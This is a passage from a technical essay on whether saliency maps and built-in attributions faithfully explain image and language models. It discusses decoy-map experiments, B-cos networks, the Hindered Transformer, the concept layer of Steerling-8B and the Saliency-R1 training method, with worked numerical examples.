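A decisive experiment would show every reader the AI's answer and confidence, and randomly assign each reader to see no map, the real map or a decoy. The decoy should look as convincing as the real map but be made without using the model, like the salient-object heatmaps. The cases should include mistakes the AI actually made, not just planted ones, and an independent standard should be used to identify them.

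If the real map, but not the decoy, leads readers to follow a smaller share of the model's wrong advice without rejecting more of its right advice, the real map is giving them information about the model. If the decoy works equally well, the benefit comes from something else, such as drawing the eye to the lesion. That benefit may still justify showing the map to a radiologist, but not describing it as the model's reason for its answer.

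The existing decoy results suggest that whether a map helps people depends on the task. People needed a map of the network itself to predict the output of a network that relied on snow, but they could judge whether a label on an everyday photograph was right almost as well with an outline of the object. Help with judging labels is less dependable, because it would stay the same if someone replaced the network with one that relies on a hospital marker. A further test would be to swap the networks without telling the readers and see which group notices.

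A map can also be useful as a warning sign, whatever it explains. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four algorithms for classifying bowel polyps were more accurate when more of the heatmap covered the polyp. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* made a similar observation and advised radiologists to be wary of predictions whose heatmap extended beyond the tumour's edge. Such a rule will miss errors made when the heatmap stays inside the tumour, and it will cast doubt on correct predictions based on the surrounding tissue. Before adopting it, a hospital should check whether it catches mistakes that a low confidence score wouldn't.

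## Models built so that their attributions hold

The tests so far check whether a map describes a finished model. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin, who published the matching maps of the husky and the flute, wants developers to stop explaining black boxes after the fact and use models whose explanation is part of the computation.

Her main argument is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where. "Wrong" is too strong for saliency maps, since an occlusion score can measure one drop in output exactly without copying the model. But the score leaves out nearly everything else the model does.

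Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. This example may not carry over to photographs and text, because no short list of rules about pixels could identify a goldfinch. A model with a built-in explanation can also appear transparent without being so.

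### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced B-cos networks for images in 2022. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos unit keeps $w$ at length 1 and also multiplies by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$(w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}.$$

With $B = 2$, a unit gives its full output only when the input points in the same direction as its weights. Once the input is known, the cosine is just a number, so each layer amounts to a table of weights times its input. Multiplying the tables of all the layers gives a single one:

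$$f(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_1(x)\, x = W(x)\, x.$$

The score of pixel $i$ for class $c$ is $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$, and the scores add up to the logit.

The attributions in these networks add up exactly to the logit, as gradient × input does in a ReLU network without bias terms. These networks differ in their use of the cosine, which rewards weights that line up with the patterns in the image. The rows of $W(x)$ therefore tend to look like the parts of the object that matter, and the maps are much clearer than ordinary gradients. Since the design encourages this clarity, it isn't separate evidence that a map is right.

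The contributions are exact for a given input, but they don't reliably predict the output for a different one, because $W(x)$ changes with the input. For example, when a single unit with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = 2$ receives $x = (3, 4)$, the input and the weights point the same way, so the output is 5, and the features contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Going by the map, setting the second feature to zero should leave 1.8, but the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output is only 1.08.

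### An image transformer that adds up patches

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, remove connections from a vision transformer until its output is a sum over patches. They call the result the Hindered Transformer, or HiT. It works like this:

1. Each patch token covers 8 × 8 pixels of the photograph.
2. In each block, a small network processes every patch token separately. The patches don't attend to one another.
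3. The classification token adds up information from the patches, weighted by attention. In an ordinary transformer, a non-linear network would then process this sum and blend its parts. HiT leaves that step out.
4. The last layer is linear, so it can score each part of the sum separately.

If $u_{l,v}$ is what patch $v$ adds in block $l$, including an equal share of the constants, and $w_c$ holds the last layer's weights for class $c$, the logit is

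$$S_c = \sum_l \sum_v w_c \cdot u_{l,v}.$$

Adding up a patch's terms over all blocks gives its score in the saliency map.

This costs accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the larger versions of the models, with DeiT3 as the ordinary transformer:

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| HiT | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 |
| HiT without pooling | 71.5 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
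| B-cos transformer | 74.4 | – | – |

On ImageNet, the error rate rises from 16.4% to 25.0%. Jeanneret and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy reasonable, though a hospital might not, and they suspect that longer training would recover some of it.

They also compared HiT's own maps with Grad-CAM and attention rollout on the same network, so differences in the scores come from the maps. For the version without pooling, the area under the insertion curve on ImageNet was 0.65 for the built-in map, 0.39 for rollout and 0.36 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). The areas under the deletion curve were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.15, in the same order (lower is better). The built-in maps also changed substantially in the randomisation test. This is good evidence that an after-the-fact method can miss much of what a network uses, at least on this architecture.

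### What a patch's contribution contains

Even in HiT, a patch's score also depends on the other patches. Each patch gets an attention score for how well it matches the classification token's query, and a softmax over all the patches turns these scores into weights, so changing one patch changes every other patch's weight. The attention scores also depend on information from the whole image that the classification token received in earlier blocks.

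Suppose two patches have equal attention scores and would give logits of 6 and 2 on their own. Each gets a weight of 1/2, so they contribute 3 and 1, and the logit is 4. If we replace the first patch with a blank one that has the same attention score and a value of 0, the logit falls by 3. If we instead remove the first patch from the attention step, the second gets all the weight and the logit falls by only 2. The map's value of 3 for the first patch therefore matches the effect of blanking it but not of removing it, even though the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

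Pooling also mixes the patches' content. The standard HiT twice averages each 2 × 2 group of neighbouring tokens, so that one token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The map divides a merged token's score equally among its patches. This equal split is a convention, because the network processes the merged token non-linearly, and nobody can tell which patches mattered. Without pooling, the maps are finer and do better in removal tests, but the model is less accurate. A stronger, convolutional form of pooling raised the accuracy of a smaller HiT from 65.6% to 75.9%, but Jeanneret and colleagues rejected it because it mixes the patches further.

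Their criticism of another design, ProtoPFormer, shows how a model can appear more transparent than it is. ProtoPFormer classifies a photograph by comparing its patches with learned examples, and on birds it matches the accuracy of ordinary transformers. But the patch tokens exchange information through attention before the comparison. A token over the bird's wing may therefore carry evidence from the branch, and its match with a learned example of a wing may reflect the branch instead.

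### Language models with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that after-the-fact attributions are unreliable because nobody trained the model to make them true. The team includes Adebayo, who led the work on randomisation tests. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions.

The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If $\Delta$ is the actual change in the logit and $\hat\Delta$ is the change implied by the scores, then

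$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for the intervention. Gradients can fail on agreement, because a slope needn't predict the effect of removing a word. Occlusion can fail on validity if the model never saw the replacement in training.

Madsen and colleagues built both conditions into the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters:

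1. **Label the text.** They used a language model to tag short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, and trained an annotator to label about 11 billion passages with them.
2. **Hide words.** During training, a mask marker replaces random words and the model learns to fill them in. A masked word thus becomes a familiar form of absence, unlike a black pixel or a vector of zeros.
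3. **Add a concept layer.** Just before the last layer, the model splits its internal vector $h$ into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.
4. **Penalise evasions.** The training loss penalises missed concepts, a large remainder, and overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Training also drops the remainder at random, so that the model can't depend on it too much.

The split in the third step is

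$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $k_i$ is how active named concept $i$ is and $K_i$ is its learned vector. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the logit for the next word splits in the same way, and concept $i$ contributes $k_i K_i \cdot W_y$ to word $y$, where $W_y$ holds that word's weights.

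The contributions add up exactly, but only because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would add up even if the activations $k_i$ were random numbers. They also agree exactly with the effect of editing a concept at this layer if one keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed. If the program recalculated $\varepsilon$ after the edit, the new $\varepsilon$ would cancel the edit and the output wouldn't change.

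So the size of the remainder matters more than the exact sum. Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of each logit, which averages 87.6% for Steerling-8B. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, and it uses absolute values. If the named concepts contribute 10, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 95%, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

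A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would misunderstand what had changed. As a check on the names, a language model rated how well each label matched the words its concept promoted most strongly, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

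In a more demanding test, Madsen and colleagues injected a concept's vector into earlier layers to see whether the text would turn towards that concept. On a late checkpoint from the main training run, about a third of the 72 concepts tested never became active, however strong the injection. They trace this to the lack of such injections in training, which means the intervention failed their own validity condition. They added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

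They define a word's score as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that word, which is occlusion with a replacement the model saw in training. But they compute the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The usual version of that method moves all the words from mask to word together, through blends that never appeared in training, and its result can differ from occlusion, as the AND/OR table showed. Masking one word at a time would measure the defined change directly. The four measures they track as models grow all concern the concepts, so those measures don't establish how well the word scores work.

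Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tested that effect more directly by comparing pairs of smaller models with and without the layer. Across a thousandfold range of computation, the layer shifted the scaling curve by a small, fixed amount, with no growing penalty. The concept library stays the same size, so it takes up about 89% of a model built on 10 million parameters but 4% of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the trend at larger scales harder to estimate.

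### Rewarding a model for its maps

Another approach keeps the architecture and trains the model until its after-the-fact maps look right. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL, which writes out its reasoning before answering questions about images. The map adds up what each image token contributes directly to the logits through attention, and follows these contributions through the written reasoning to the answer. It leaves out negative contributions and all indirect ones.

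They used 8,080 images on which people had drawn a box around the region needed to answer the question. For each question, the model produced eight answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had three parts: one for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one for the map,

$$\frac{\text{total score inside the box}}{\text{total score in the whole image}}.$$

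The 7-billion-parameter model's share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. Similar training without a reward for the map raised it to 25.3%, so the map reward accounts for a little under half of the gain. Twelve volunteers also rated the new maps higher, at an average of 4.5 out of 5 against 3.6, but their ratings measure only how plausible the maps look.

A higher share can mean two different things, as these invented contributions to a logit of 5 show:

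| | Direct, inside the box | Direct, outside | Indirect, outside | Map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40% |
| Better focus | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Better picture only | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

In the last row, the model depends on the background as much as before, but by a route the map omits. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may not be the most faithful, and cite earlier studies in which indirect contributions were minor. Those results may not hold for a model trained to reduce direct contributions from outside the box. The image tokens are also a problem because the image encoder, usually a transformer, may already have mixed the background into the tokens inside the box.

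There is some evidence that the training improved the model's answers as well as its maps. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 67.1% without the map reward and 68.6% with it. When only the map was rewarded, accuracy was 68.0%. But more than half of the 1.5-point gain comes from a single benchmark, in which the model has to find the odd one out in an image.

The noise test addresses the question more directly. Gong and colleagues added random noise to either the foreground or the background of the test images and recorded the model's accuracy, which was 70.8% for the original model and 74.4% for Saliency-R1 on clean images. If we assume that stronger noise does more harm, these are the losses in percentage points:

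| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, weaker | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Foreground, stronger | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Background, weaker | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Background, stronger | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Saliency-R1 loses more accuracy than the original model when the noise is in the foreground, which suggests that it relies more on the relevant region. Gong and colleagues also state that it loses less when the noise is in the background, but it loses at least as many points as the original model in every condition. (Relative to its higher starting accuracy, its loss from the stronger background noise is slightly smaller, 21% against 22%.) The map has become dimmer outside the box, yet noise there does about as much damage as before. At least part of the improvement in the map may therefore not reflect a change in what the model relies on.

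The comparison also needs a fairer control, the version trained without the map reward, because Saliency-R1 differs from the original model in all of its additional training. Gong and colleagues' main evidence that their map is faithful comes from deletion and insertion tests on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before this training. Repeating those tests afterwards would show whether the map still highlights the pixels that matter once the model has been rewarded for where the map is bright.
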